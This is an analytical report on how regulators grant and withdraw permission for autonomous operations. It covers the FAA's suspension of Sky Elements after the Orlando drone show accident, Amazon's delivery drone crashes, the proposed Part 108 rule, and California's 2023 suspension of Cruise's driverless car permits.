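The FAA's use of its power over waivers is hard to trace, but the Orlando light show of December 2024 left a fairly full public record. A falling drone hit a seven-year-old boy there, in a crowd that ABC News' *FAA probes holiday drone show accident that injured a boy in Florida* put in the thousands. The FAA would have heard of that accident without a report, but after most accidents it depends on the operator to come forward.

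### Who must report an accident, and how fast

Someone flying under a waiver has two separate reporting duties. Section 107.9 (eCFR, *Safety event reporting*) requires the pilot to report to the FAA, and eCFR's *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* requires notifying the NTSB.

| | Report to the FAA | Notice to the NTSB |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The pilot in command | The operator, usually the company |
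| Deadline | 10 calendar days | Immediately, with a written report within 10 days of an accident |
| Injury | Serious injury or any loss of consciousness | Death or serious injury |
| Damage to other people's property | Over $500 | Over $25,000 |
| Failures that hurt no one | Not covered | Listed events, such as a flight control failure, a fire in the air or a lost propeller blade |

The NTSB counts an injury as serious if, for example, it keeps someone in hospital for more than 48 hours or involves an internal organ. Losing the drone counts as an accident only if the drone has an airworthiness certificate, which Part 107 does not require. Until 2022, the loss counted only if the drone weighed 300 pounds or more. According to the NTSB's *Amendment to the Definition of Unmanned Aircraft Accident* (2022), the board dropped the weight test because lighter drones had begun to fly in riskier settings,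 such as out of sight and over populated areas. Under either test, a company with a waiver can destroy a 25-pound drone without the loss counting as an accident.

Suppose the power line company's drone runs out of battery and falls through the roof of a greenhouse, causing $2,000 of damage. The pilot has ten days to tell the FAA, and the company probably doesn't have to report the crash to the NTSB. If the same drone falls in an open field, the pilot doesn't have to tell the FAA, even though the battery failed in the same way.

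A privacy assessment by the FAA (2026) describes the online form that pilots use to report accidents. The form asks for a name, contact details, the place and the kind of harm, and has a box for further details. The pilot's certificate number and the drone's registration number are optional. If the pilot omits both, FAA staff may have little more than a name to connect the accident to a waiver.

Some permissions add reporting duties. The FAA's *Other Information and Best Practices* notes that authorizations under Part 91 contain specific terms on reporting accidents. The FAA also asks light show companies, but not Drone Express, for quarterly figures.

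### What went wrong in Orlando

The Sky Elements crew laid out the 500 drones in a grid on a small peninsula in Lake Eola. Each weighed a little over two pounds. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, about five of them did not accept the launch data. The crew worked on the Wi-Fi equipment and had all 500 on the network about five minutes before showtime. They then restarted the whole fleet. Two drones still showed a fault, so the crew removed them, armed the rest and started the countdown.

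The drones took off at about 6:30 p.m., and the layers of the formation rose unevenly. The crew had not sent the file containing the final flight paths. When the drones lit up and moved toward their first picture, they shifted position and height and began to collide. Many fell, and one shot toward the audience and hit the boy in the face and chest. His parents said it knocked him out, and he had open-heart surgery the next day, according to FOX 35's *Universal Orlando drones*. The city cancelled the evening's second show.

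Every remaining drone had shown green after the restart, despite a serious error. Evidently the display could show a drone as ready to fly without confirming that it held the right flight paths.

The crew had also made two mistakes with the safety boundary. Light show drones typically have a "hard fence", a limit at which software cuts the motors. The company's logs showed that the whole show was rotated by seven degrees, which put the fence too close to the audience. The crew had also set the fence to five meters instead of the company's standard of one. A seven-degree rotation moves a point 100 meters from the pivot by about 12 meters, so the rotation may well have mattered more than the extra four meters, though some of that movement may not have been toward the crowd.

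The accident happened in clear weather with a light wind and affected about 48 of the 498 drones that flew, or nearly one in ten. The company recovered about 42 of them, police recovered one, and five probably sank in the lake. Investigators had good evidence because each drone recorded its own flight on a memory card.

A correctly placed fence would have reduced the danger but not removed it. The AAIB, Britain's air accident investigator, described a show of 540 drones of the same model in which one climbed out of formation to 196 meters. Its motors cut automatically once it was outside the fence, but it still landed 50 meters beyond a safety area that extended 60 meters from the show, because a drone that loses power at a greater height can travel farther before it lands. The operator, the software developers and the manufacturer traced the climb to false altitude readings, possibly caused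 by vibration from a worn motor.

### From suspension to a new waiver

The FAA announced an investigation on Monday, December 23, two days after the show. The Dallas Observer's *NYE Drone Show at Reunion Tower Cancelled After Orlando Accident* reported that the Reunion Tower show was cancelled that Friday because the FAA had suspended the company's waiver, so the suspension came no later than that day. The pilot then had four days left to file the report that section 107.9 requires.

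The suspension applied nationwide. Fox News reported that Sky Elements could not legally perform shows without the waiver, and DroneXL counted at least five major shows cancelled as a result. The FAA probably relied on Provision 3, the standard clause that lets it stop flights without ending the waiver.

Other permissions depended on the suspended one. On December 3, the FAA had signed a certificate allowing Sky Elements to fly as high as 800 feet over New Orleans for a week in February 2025. That certificate waived only the height limit, so the company was to combine it with its show waiver, number 107W-2024-02478. The show waiver ran until July 2025 and was apparently the one the FAA suspended. Without a show waiver, a pilot could have flown only one drone at 800 feet.

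The company's return then went roughly as follows:

- **January 16, 2025:** The NTSB publishes its preliminary report, 26 days after the accident.
- **April 11, 2025:** A new waiver takes effect, valid until March 31, 2027, according to KennythePirate's *Will Drones Return to Universal Orlando's Nighttime Show* (2025). It covers one place, the backlot of the Universal Orlando theme park.
- **June 5, 2025:** The FAA signs a certificate for a July show in New Mexico, to be combined with a new Sky Elements show waiver. The company's permission therefore reached beyond Universal by then.
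- **July 4, 2025:** The company's pilots fly 25 shows within 24 hours, by the count of Sky Elements (2025).
- **December 28, 2025:** The company flies 4,979 drones over Las Vegas, according to The Droning Company's *Sky Elements Awarded GUINNESS WORLD RECORD for "Stranger Things" Drone Show* (2026).
- **February 2026:** The FAA lets the company fly over people for a specific event, under a certificate that lasts until the end of November. In April the FAA grants a similar permission for one day.

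The return appears to have happened in stages, from one site to many and then to flights over people. The FAA may have planned it that way, or it may have approved the requests in the order the company made them.

The suspension ended sooner than the FAA had first indicated. FOX 35's *FAA announces suspension restricting drone company after holiday show mishap* reported that it would remain in place while the NTSB investigated, which the board said could take up to two years. The FAA issued the new waiver after 16 weeks. Almost two years after the accident, the NTSB does not appear to have published a final report.

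Waiting for it would have been hard to justify. The missing file, the rotation and the fence setting were all known by mid-January, and a two-year stoppage could have put Sky Elements out of business however much it improved. But the FAA did need evidence that the company had fixed these problems. Requiring a new waiver, instead of simply lifting the suspension, put the burden of proof back on the company.

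Sky Elements first proposed more time on site before a show, a call to the chief pilot or a deputy to verify that the crew had completed every step, and more training. It later added a second licensed pilot at each show to check the preparations independently. Although the company called the accident an isolated incident caused by actions outside its procedures, its remedies suggest that the procedures contributed, since they had left one crew short of time and without a second check.

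The FAA did not publish how long it suspended the pilot's certificate or what the "multiple safety violations" behind the suspension were, and its announcement mentions no penalty for the company. The waiver certificates it signed before the accident and in June 2025 name the same Responsible Person. The public record shows a lasting consequence only for the pilot, while the company lost several months of business and then resumed operating.

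### Would the new conditions have prevented it?

The FAA issued Sky Elements' most extensive show waiver in June 2026. It runs for two years, allows up to 1,000 drones per pilot and has 31 special provisions. Several of these provisions closely match the Orlando failures.

| What happened in Orlando | What the crew must do under the 2026 waiver |
|---|---|
| The final flight paths never reached the drones | Upload the flight plan to each drone; two certified pilots sign a checklist before takeoff |
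| The show was rotated by seven degrees | Re-evaluate and complete a new checklist after any change in the direction of flight or the fences |
| The hard fence was in the wrong place | Keep minimum distances between the flight area and the fences, and a restricted area beyond them |
| The show continued after the collisions | Land at once after a collision between drones, unless the drones respond with a normal automatic recovery |

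The two signatures are probably the most useful of these, because a second pilot who checks for the file can notice that it is missing. The condition on changes is weaker because it works only when the crew knows it has changed something, and nobody in Orlando seems to have noticed the rotation. A crew could make the same mistake again and see no reason to fill in a new checklist.

The Orlando pilot judged it safer to let the show finish, but the new landing rule would have required him to land the drones after the first uncontrolled collision. Whether that would have been safer is unknown. Drones told to land immediately come down roughly where they are, so the rule protects spectators only if the show is still in the right place.

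There is little evidence that the FAA imposed these conditions in response to the Orlando accident. In May 2025 it gave nearly identical terms to Arthur Rozzi Pyrotechnics, a Cincinnati company, so they are a standard set for light shows. Some may predate the accident.

Sky Elements' certificate is stricter than Rozzi's in some respects and looser in others. Sky Elements may fly only at the location in its application, and its certificate lasts two years. Rozzi may use any site that passes its selection procedure, for four years. But Rozzi must post one observer for every 250 drones, while Sky Elements needs one for every 500. Rozzi must also notify the local FAA office 72 hours before each show, while Sky Elements must do so only before the first show of each season. The FAA may have relaxed its standard terms between 2025 and 2026, or it may see less need for notice when a company keeps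 returning to the same site.

Every quarter, both companies must email the FAA the number of shows, the average number of drones, and the total collisions, injuries and "dropouts", meaning drones that flew home or landed early because something was wrong. Drones that fail to launch do not count as dropouts, so the early signs of trouble in Orlando, five drones that did not accept their data and two that the crew removed, would not have appeared as dropouts in the quarterly figures.

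### Amazon's crashes

Amazon's delivery drones fly under an air carrier certificate and exemptions, so the FAA cannot stop them by suspending a waiver. Gil (2026), in *Amazon's Seven-Minute Shampoo Drone Delivery Ends in a Federal Investigation*, puts the weight of the current model, the MK30, at about 83 pounds, some 38 times that of an Orlando show drone. Gil lists four crashes in just over a year.

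| Date | Place | What happened | Reported federal response |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Tolleson, Arizona | Two drones hit the boom of a construction crane | FAA and NTSB investigations |
| November 2025 | Waco, Texas | A drone struck an internet cable | FAA investigation |
| February 2026 | Richardson, Texas | A drone hit an apartment building | Not specified |
| November 20, 2026 | Huntington Woods, Michigan | A drone struck a cable, then a garage, and caught in power lines | FAA investigation; NTSB gathering information |

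The Michigan drone had just lowered a bottle of shampoo into a backyard. The customer, Jim Brennan, said it hit a fiber-optic cable on the way up, lost a propeller and struggled to climb before it came down on his neighbor's garage. No one was hurt. Gil quoted the NTSB as saying it had not decided whether to conduct a full investigation, while Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* describes both agencies as investigating.

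This crash does not seem to be an "accident" under the NTSB's reporting rules, because no one was injured and the drone presumably has no airworthiness certificate. But operators must also immediately report the release of a propeller blade in the air, so if Brennan is right, Amazon probably had to notify the NTSB and preserve the wreckage. An Amazon team reached the scene within ten minutes and removed the drone that evening with help from the power company. The rules allow an operator to move wreckage to protect the public, which would cover a drone tangled in power lines.

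Gil reports no FAA order to stop flying after any of the four crashes, and does not say how long Amazon paused flights, if it did. The company's figure of nearly 6,000 flights a day, in an article published five days after the Michigan crash, suggests that most of its network kept operating. The only change Gil describes is that Brennan's home is now on a no-drone list. Amazon also offered to help pay for the garage and gave its owner a $100 gift card. The company says it investigates whenever a delivery goes wrong and uses the findings to improve the service, but the article does not describe any such improvement.

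Meanwhile the service was growing quickly. In *Amazon Prime Air drone delivery is expanding to nearly 500 US cities*, an August announcement on Amazon's own site, Greenawalt (2026) put the increase at sixfold by the end of the year. Amazon then had 11 US sites, each serving about 175 square miles. The announcement promotes a system that lets the drones monitor the airspace themselves, but all four crashes involved things attached to the ground, and two of them, a year apart, involved cables. Cables are thin and often missing from maps, so they may be a weak point for this kind of delivery. If so, flying to more backyards will expose the drones to more of them.

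### A regulator's suspension and a company's pause

Sky Elements lost its permission within a week of one accident. Amazon kept flying, and its four crashes do not seem to have delayed its expansion. The most obvious reason for the difference is that a child nearly died in front of a crowd in the Sky Elements accident, while Gil mentions no injuries in the Amazon crashes. It probably also mattered that a waiver is easier to withdraw than an air carrier certificate. Amazon's drones also had to pass a longer review before they carried a package, which gives the FAA some reason to be patient.

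The weakness in waiting for an injury is that the same fault can drop an 83-pound drone on a garage or on the person standing beside it, depending partly on luck. A second cable strike is evidence that the first did not lead to a sufficient fix, even if both did little damage. It would not justify grounding the fleet, but the FAA could reasonably ask Amazon to stop deliveries to addresses with overhead cables until it shows how the drones will avoid them. Amazon did something similar for Brennan, and this would extend it to everyone with the same hazard.

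A company can usually pause faster and more precisely than a regulator. It has the flight logs, knows which sites share a fault, and can ground its drones without giving notice or proving a violation. It can also stop after an event that no rule requires it to report. Restarting is more difficult because the company sets the test for resuming, judges whether it has passed, and bears the cost of each day it waits. Amazon, for example, had promised service to customers in nearly 500 places by a fixed date. Outsiders cannot tell whether a short pause means engineers found the fault quickly or did not look for long.

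A customer can also pause drone flights. Universal stopped using drones in its nightly show in December 2024 without giving an official reason. When the FAA allowed them to return the following April, KennythePirate could not say whether the park would use them when the show reopened three days later. The park's reputation depends on its guests' safety, and it had little need for drones in a show that also had fireworks and fountains, so it could be more cautious than the FAA or the operator. Someone in Brennan's neighborhood has less choice, because the drone that landed on the garage was making a delivery next door.

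The FAA's suspension was blunt by comparison. It stopped shows in cities where nothing had gone wrong, some of them a few days before New Year's Eve. But the weak points, a rushed crew and no second check, could have appeared at any of the company's shows, so a nationwide stop was reasonable until the cause was clear. The company could not lift the suspension on its own judgment that it was ready. The public could see that the suspension had happened and, from the later certificates, roughly what the company had to do afterward.

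### Can anyone calculate an accident rate?

The FAA cannot calculate an accident rate from Section 107.9 reports, however complete they are. Pilots report the flights that caused harm, but nobody reports the others, and a rate requires a count of all flights collected on the same basis as the count of accidents.

The light show figures are enough to calculate an accident rate. Multiplying a company's shows in a quarter by its average number of drones gives the number of drone flights, and the same email lists collisions and injuries. The rate would still depend on the unit. The Orlando accident destroyed or lost about 10 percent of the drones, but it was one accident in one show, and a spectator cares mostly about the risk per show. Sky Elements' 25 shows in a day are too few to estimate the risk of a serious injury, which may be rarer than one in a thousand shows. The FAA would have to pool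 the figures from every company over several years, and its record with the monthly reports of 2015 gives some reason to doubt that anyone is doing so.

The available figures allow only a very rough estimate of Amazon's crash rate. The company says it has delivered hundreds of thousands of packages in 2026, so somewhere between 200,000 and one million. Gil lists two crashes this year, or one for every 100,000 to 500,000 deliveries. With so few crashes, the underlying average over the same flights could be anywhere from about 0.24 to 7.2 by the usual statistical standard. Taking both uncertainties together, the rate could be as high as one crash in 28,000 deliveries or as low as one in four million.

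The crash count is also doubtful because it includes only crashes that reached the news, and a drone that comes down in an empty lot may never make the news. Amazon's figure of 6,000 flights a day does not help much either, since that is the recent pace and the drones flew less often earlier in the year.

The absence of injuries is even weaker evidence. If Amazon's drones had made 500,000 flights without hurting anyone, the injury rate could still be as high as about one in 170,000 flights. At 6,000 flights a day, that would mean an injury about once a month. The real rate is probably much lower, but the public data are not enough to confirm that. Amazon calls its accidents extremely rare, which may be true per flight. If the crash rate stays the same and flights increase sixfold, two crashes in about eleven months become roughly a dozen a year.

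## Why is the FAA replacing many waivers with a general rule?

If drone delivery grows as fast as Amazon and Zipline plan, the FAA will have to permit far more out-of-sight flying than it can review one operator at a time. FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* reported that about 240 operators had permission for such flights and that a general rule could open them to thousands.

The work of reviewing waivers grows with the number of applicants. The FAA decided about 4,300 Part 107 applications in 2024, judging by the number of approvals that year and AUVSI's estimate of the approval rate. Successful applicants also come back for amendments and renewals.

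AUVSI's *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations* calls the waiver system a patchwork that has made new uses possible but limited their growth. AUVSI represents companies that want to fly more, but the waiver certificates support its point. The FAA writes most of them from a shared set of clauses, and when a clause suits hundreds of operators, the agency can write it once in a regulation.

A general rule also has a drawback, because its limits have to suit every operator who qualifies. Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* reports that some operators expect to lose freedoms they have. Police departments, for example, can get nationwide waivers to fly up to 200 feet above the ground, and in some cases up to 400 feet above infrastructure, including in dense cities. Those waivers do not limit the area or the number of drones, whereas the proposed permits would.

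### What Part 108 would put in place

The FAA and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) published the proposed rule, Part 108, on August 7, 2025. The TSA would set security requirements for operators. The rule would cover flight beyond visual line of sight, generally below 400 feet and at no more than 87 knots, and would not allow drones to carry people. Flights within sight would stay under Part 107, so a light show company would still need a waiver to let one pilot fly hundreds of drones.

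Operators would need either a permit or a certificate. Permits would cover lower-risk work in eight categories: package delivery, agriculture, aerial surveying, civic interest, training, flight testing, demonstrations and recreation. The FAA could issue them promptly, according to its *Fact Sheet BVLOS*. Certificates would cover larger or riskier operations and bring closer FAA oversight.

| | Part 107 BVLOS waiver | Part 108 permit | Part 108 certificate |
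|---|---|---|---|
| Suited to | One operation that the applicant describes | Lower-risk work in eight categories | Larger or higher-risk work |
| Where the main limits are | Special provisions and the holder's application | The regulation | The regulation, with added company-wide safety duties |
| Paid delivery for others | Not allowed | Drones up to 55 pounds, 100 active at once | Beyond the permit limits |
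| Who answers to the FAA | A certified pilot and a Responsible Person | The company, through an operations supervisor | The company, through an operations supervisor |

Drone Express's drones are small enough that it could probably deliver for pay under a permit instead of an air carrier certificate. Amazon's current drone is too heavy for a delivery permit, so Amazon would need a Part 108 certificate.

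The proposed rule would also set requirements by population density. *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025), a lawyer's summary of the proposal, explains that the FAA would sort places into density categories using LandScan USA, a population map from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. A delivery permit would cover only areas up to the third category, and a company that wanted to serve denser neighborhoods would need a certificate. Looking up an area's category would replace judging each route, much as the FAA's published height limits did for airspace requests near airports.

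The general rule would move responsibility from the pilot to the company. According to DRONELIFE, it would have no individual pilot certification like the one in Part 107. Each company would name an operations supervisor responsible for compliance and training, and flight coordinators to oversee the drones in the air. A coordinator could oversee only as many drones as they could manage in both normal flight and an emergency.

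Two smaller requirements would help inspectors find operators, which they struggled to do in 2016. Every commercial operator would need a main base in the United States and a physical address where the FAA can reach it. FLYING also reports that operators would have to register takeoff and landing sites in advance. Registering sites would probably help more, since it would show inspectors where the drones fly.

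### Standards for aircraft and traffic data

Under the proposal, industry bodies would write standards, and manufacturers would test their drones against them and set the operating limits. The FAA would not examine each drone model as it does a conventional aircraft. Manufacturers would remain responsible for safety after the sale and would have to keep the design data that repairs depend on.

Manufacturers' declarations could provide better evidence than waiver applications do. The FAA does not evaluate a drone's software when it reviews a waiver, whereas a manufacturer could spread the cost of thorough testing over every drone it sells. But the manufacturer would be testing its own product. Autonomy Global's *The Fine Print of Part 108* objects that this creates a conflict of interest and that, without independent validation, operators may learn only afterward what counts as acceptable.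 The FAA's guidance already expects independent checking for higher-risk waivers, and it would be odd to ask for less when the same drone could be flying for hundreds of companies.

A companion rule, Part 146, would license automated data service providers. These companies run the software that lets drones share their planned routes, so that no two plan to be in the same place at the same time. An operator could hire a provider or become one itself, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark proposed rule may open American skies to expanded commercial drone deployments*. A provider could rely on outside software vendors that it does not control, as long as the whole service meets the requirements.

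The FAA would then have fewer organizations to watch closely, which would make oversight more practical. But it would face a harder choice when one of them failed, because suspending a provider could stop every operator that depended on it, including those that had done nothing wrong, unless they had a second provider ready.

### Withdrawing a permit or certificate

How easily the FAA could withdraw a Part 108 document depends on how the final rule classifies it. The rule could treat the document like an air carrier certificate, whose holder can appeal to the NTSB, or like a waiver, which the FAA can cancel without such an appeal.

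A Part 108 operating certificate resembles an air carrier certificate. A large company would build its business on it and accept continuing oversight in return, so there is a good case for letting the company appeal a withdrawal. The FAA could still withdraw the certificate without waiting for a violation, but a judge could review whether safety and the public interest required it.

Permits are harder to classify. If the FAA issues them quickly based on a form, it also needs to be able to withdraw them quickly. As with a cancelled waiver, a hearing soon after the withdrawal would protect the holder without delaying the FAA.

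The lack of a pilot certificate changes enforcement more than either document does. The FAA has mostly acted against individuals, but under Part 108 a flight coordinator would have no licence to lose. The FAA could fine the company, or suspend a permit that also covers dozens of drones and employees who had done nothing wrong. A coordinator fired for recklessness could move to another company unless the final rule gives the FAA a way to prevent it.

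That arrangement puts pressure on the right party when a company's procedures are at fault, as they partly were at Sky Elements. A company that could lose its permit has more reason to hire a second person to check the flight files than one that expects the FAA to punish the pilot. But this works only if the FAA is willing to suspend companies' permits, and its record with waivers shows little sign of that.

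Common standards for aircraft would also let the FAA ground every drone of a faulty model with one decision, if the final rule allows the agency to withdraw its acceptance of a model. Today, if a model turned out to lose its radio link in heavy rain, the FAA would have to find every waiver that names it and act on each.

A permission can also end by expiring. Expiry matters more when the FAA reviews applications less closely, but renewal would be of little use if the holder only filled in the same form again. It would be much more useful if the FAA also asked for the number of flights, lost links and unplanned landings since the last approval.

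### What would happen to existing waivers

Part 108 would also end many current permissions even when the operators had done nothing wrong. Nilsson writes that existing waivers and exemptions for out-of-sight flight would remain valid only during a transition period set by the FAA. After that, all such flights would have to comply with Part 108. Most night flyers no longer needed permission after the FAA cancelled their waivers in 2021, but operators flying out of sight would still need a permit or certificate.

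The timing could matter a great deal to holders such as Christian Stallings, whose waiver runs to 2029. DLA Piper reports that industry associations saw no clear way for such operators to move to the new system. The associations asked for a "grandfathering" route that recognizes a proven safety record. The proposal would also end new BVLOS waivers under Part 107, so an operator whose work did not fit a permit could not return to the waiver system.

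The request is reasonable, but few of these records are strong evidence of safety, because the FAA seldom inspected waiver holders or required them to report their flights. A company that has flown for three years without hurting anyone may be careful, or it may have flown very little. The FAA could accept a record as evidence if the operator supplied flight logs, and it could avoid a gap in service by letting such operators keep flying while it reviewed the logs.

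### Did the FAA learn what it needed?

BEYOND, the trial program the FAA has run with state, local and tribal governments since 2020, was supposed to be a main source of data for the general rule. In a June 2025 audit, the Inspector General counted 70,563 flights under the program, of which 48,383 went beyond the pilot's sight. Fewer than 763 of those flew without a human observer watching the airspace.

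Almost all the out-of-sight flights therefore had the safeguard that Part 108 would let operators do without. The FAA could still learn from them about radio links, batteries, crew training and public reaction, but not about how well a drone avoids other aircraft when nobody is watching, which is the main safety question about the rule.

A sample of 763 flights, about an eighth of what Amazon makes in a day, is also very small for estimating the rate of rare events. Even if none of those flights had an accident, the true accident rate could be as high as about one in 250 flights at 95% confidence.

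The auditors found misclassified data as well, which may be why they could give only an upper limit for flights without observers. They also found that the FAA had made little use of the program's data in its rulemaking. This is the more serious failing, because better trials would not have helped if the people writing the rule did not look at the results. GAO similarly found that the FAA was not analyzing its waiver reviews for lessons.

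The FAA also had sources other than BEYOND. Delivery companies were flying without observers under exemptions, and the agency could draw on an advisory committee's proposal. Parts of the FAA's proposed rule seem to come from its experience with waivers. Nilsson describes a provision that would let operators fly within 50 feet of structures and other obstacles without further authorization, similar to the shielded flights the FAA now allows police departments to make.

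The FAA seems to have learned from the waivers which conditions operators could accept and which ones it kept reusing. It learned much less about how often operators broke those conditions, or how often a safeguard failed without causing harm, because it seldom collected either figure. Thresholds such as 100 delivery drones per permit are therefore mostly judgments. The FAA could still test them after the rule takes effect if it requires operators to report failures and assigns staff to read the reports.

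### Who gives way to whom

The most disputed part of the proposed Part 108 is its right-of-way rule for drones and crewed aircraft. Today a drone must give way to every other aircraft unless the FAA waives that requirement. Under Part 108, a drone would still have to give way to any aircraft that broadcasts its position, either through ADS-B Out, the standard transmitter on many crewed aircraft, or through simpler "electronic conspicuity" equipment. In some circumstances, a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position would have to give way to the drone.

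According to Ryan, this would not apply to aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and heliports, in the controlled airspace around busier airports, or over the most densely populated areas. The change would therefore matter most over open country, where crop-spraying pilots often work at the same heights as drones. The National Agricultural Aviation Association warned in *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) that many of the provisions "severely endanger low-altitude crewed aircraft".

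The pilots' best argument is that they cannot give way to a drone they cannot see. Suppose a pilot flying at 120 knots could spot a small drone from a quarter of a mile, which is generous for someone also watching for wires and trees. If the drone approached head-on at its maximum speed of 87 knots, the pilot would have less than four seconds to notice it, recognize it and turn. A pilot whose transmitter had failed without warning would be in a worse position, because they would expect the drone to move when it had no signal to respond to.

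Drone companies also have a problem, because an aircraft that broadcasts nothing is hard for a drone to detect, and equipment that might detect it, such as radar, cameras or microphones, adds weight and cost. A long survey over empty land might not be worth flying with that equipment. A crewed aircraft can remove the danger much more simply by carrying a transmitter, since the drone then has to give way. The companies can also point out that the FAA already accepts receivers alone in its standard police waivers.

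The comparison with police waivers is weaker than it looks, because shielded police drones fly where crewed aircraft rarely go. Drone operators should expect low-flying aircraft over fields during spraying season.

The National Business Aviation Association (NBAA, 2025) represents more than 11,000 companies, some of which fly both crewed aircraft and drones. It supported the rule as a foundation for bringing drones into shared airspace and asked for electronic conspicuity, meaning transmitters that make aircraft detectable, on all aircraft. That seems better than a right-of-way rule alone. If neither side can detect the other, a right-of-way rule mainly determines who was at fault after a collision, while a transmitter gives the drone a chance to avoid one. There is a fair argument that the companies that gain from the new flights should help pay for the transmitters.

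The FAA evidently still considered the issue open in January 2026, when it reopened public comments on electronic conspicuity and right of way only. Daleo called this atypical in *FAA reopens Part 108 drone comments*. In February GAO published a report that, according to Ryan, identified gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft. Those gaps would matter whichever aircraft had to give way, because it would need to know where the other one was.

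### Where the rule stands

The FAA has already missed two deadlines for the general rule. Congress wanted a proposal by September 2024, and the agency published it almost eleven months late. The White House then wanted a final rule by early February 2026, but the agency was still taking comments. The official count is about 1.03 million comments.

The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews major regulations for the White House, has had the final text since July 10, 2026. As of December 3, four days before its deadline, the FAA had not issued the rule. The final version may differ from the proposal on right of way, permits or the treatment of existing waivers.

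After the FAA issues the rule, manufacturers would still need accepted standards to test against, and data providers would need certificates. The FAA and TSA also plan separate final rules for safety and security. Industry officials quoted in Aviation Week's *BVLOS Rule Will Be Starting Point, Not Finish Line* expect commercial growth to take longer than publishing the rule. Until the new system is working, operators still need waivers and exemptions to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight.

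## How did California withdraw Cruise's permission to run driverless cars?

The proposed Part 108 would make companies, rather than individual pilots, responsible for flights that nobody steers. California already regulates driverless taxis this way. In October 2023 it suspended the permits of Cruise, a San Francisco company owned mostly by General Motors (GM). Cruise's cars had no driver whose license the state could take away, and they all ran the same driving software, so a fault in one was probably in all of them.

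### Two state permissions

A company that wants to charge for driverless rides in California needs permission from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may use public roads. It issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver who can take over, testing without one, and deployment to the public. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) licenses companies that carry passengers for pay. It requires them to have a current DMV deployment permit and a Passenger Safety Plan, which covers, for example, how the company would respond to a hostile person outside the car.

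The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) set limits on Cruise's permission much like those in a drone waiver. The first permit that let Cruise charge for driverless rides, issued in 2022, covered 30 cars on selected streets, at up to 30 miles per hour, from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. and not in heavy rain or fog, according to the CPUC. Cruise had to submit a revised safety plan for approval before going beyond any of these limits.

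In December 2022 Cruise asked to carry paying passengers throughout San Francisco at any hour. The city objected that 911 callers had reported 92 unplanned stops by driverless cars in about seven months, most of them by Cruise cars, and that Cruise cars had obstructed a fire department vehicle and run over a fire hose. Cruise replied that the DMV was responsible for overseeing the cars' technical performance. In CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023), staff classed the city's concerns as policy objections, which are not proper grounds for a protest, and mainly reviewed whether the safety plan was complete and reasonable. The commission approved the expansion on August 10, 2023, and left the city's concerns for later rulemaking.

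Within days, Cruise cars froze at intersections and blocked emergency crews, and one collided with a fire truck. The DMV could suspend or revoke a permit but had no milder options, according to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing. The DMV persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily.

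### What happened on October 2

At about 9:30 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian at Fifth and Market Streets, knocking her into the path of a Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her before it stopped. It then started moving again with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour before stopping again.

Cruise later explained the second movement in a recall report. The software had not detected the person under the car. It wrongly classified the impact as a side collision and ordered the car to pull out of traffic, which is usually sensible after a minor collision.

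The fullest account of the next few weeks is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. It did not interview the officials whom Cruise had briefed, so the report is much better evidence of what Cruise knew than of what the regulators saw. Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that the firm's clients were both Cruise and GM, and that the report contains almost nothing about dealings between the two.

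More than 100 Cruise employees had learned of the dragging before the company briefed officials on October 3. The plan was to play a 45-second video from the car's cameras, let the "video speak for itself" and wait for questions. What each agency learned that day depended largely on the internet connection:

- The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, watched a video that kept failing. Cruise sent it a full copy within hours but left the dragging out of its written report.
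- DMV officials said the video they saw ended when the car first stopped. All but one of the Cruise employees present remembered playing the full version over a poor connection, and a forensic check of the computer settled nothing. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging.
- City police, fire and transport officials saw the whole video clearly, asked to see it again, and asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath. Cruise said yes.
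- The CPUC got a phone call that left out the dragging. The Cruise employee said he had offered to show the video, and the CPUC analyst swore that he had not.

The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency and asked Cruise for the complete video on October 10. Three days later, Cruise showed the DMV a longer recording that lacked the camera angles with the clearest view of the dragging. It uploaded the 45-second version only after officials objected. Two employees told the law firm that a colleague was relieved the DMV had not asked about the dragging on October 3.

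The DMV had few other sources of information about the crash. According to the California Assembly paper, the DMV's rules at the time required crash reports only for cars operating under a testing permit, and this car was providing public service under a deployment permit. Companies generally sent the reports anyway. Cruise also had the physical evidence, because police let it take the car away on the night of the crash, instead of impounding it, in return for a 14-second clip.

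### The suspension

On October 24 the California DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits, effective immediately. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cited two provisions for each permit. One concerned the cars, which the DMV judged unsafe, and the other concerned the company, which the DMV accused of misrepresenting safety information and of an omission that put the public at risk.

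A software update might have answered the first complaint. By November 2, nine days later, Cruise had an update that it said would have kept the car still after the crash. But an update could not answer the second complaint, because a regulator that doubts a company's account of a crash has reason to doubt its account of the repair as well.

The DMV had evidence from only one car, and that car was not operating under the testing permit. In its order to Cruise, the California DMV (2023) reasoned that the car's behavior raised the same concern about the test vehicles. This was a fair inference because a second Cruise car in the same position would probably have made the same mistake, whereas one human taxi driver's panic after a crash is weak evidence of how the company's other drivers would act. Cruise effectively conceded that its cars shared the problem when it recalled all 950 of its automated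 driving systems. Cars from Waymo, a rival robotaxi company, had a milder shared failure in December 2025, when a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic signals and they stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more.

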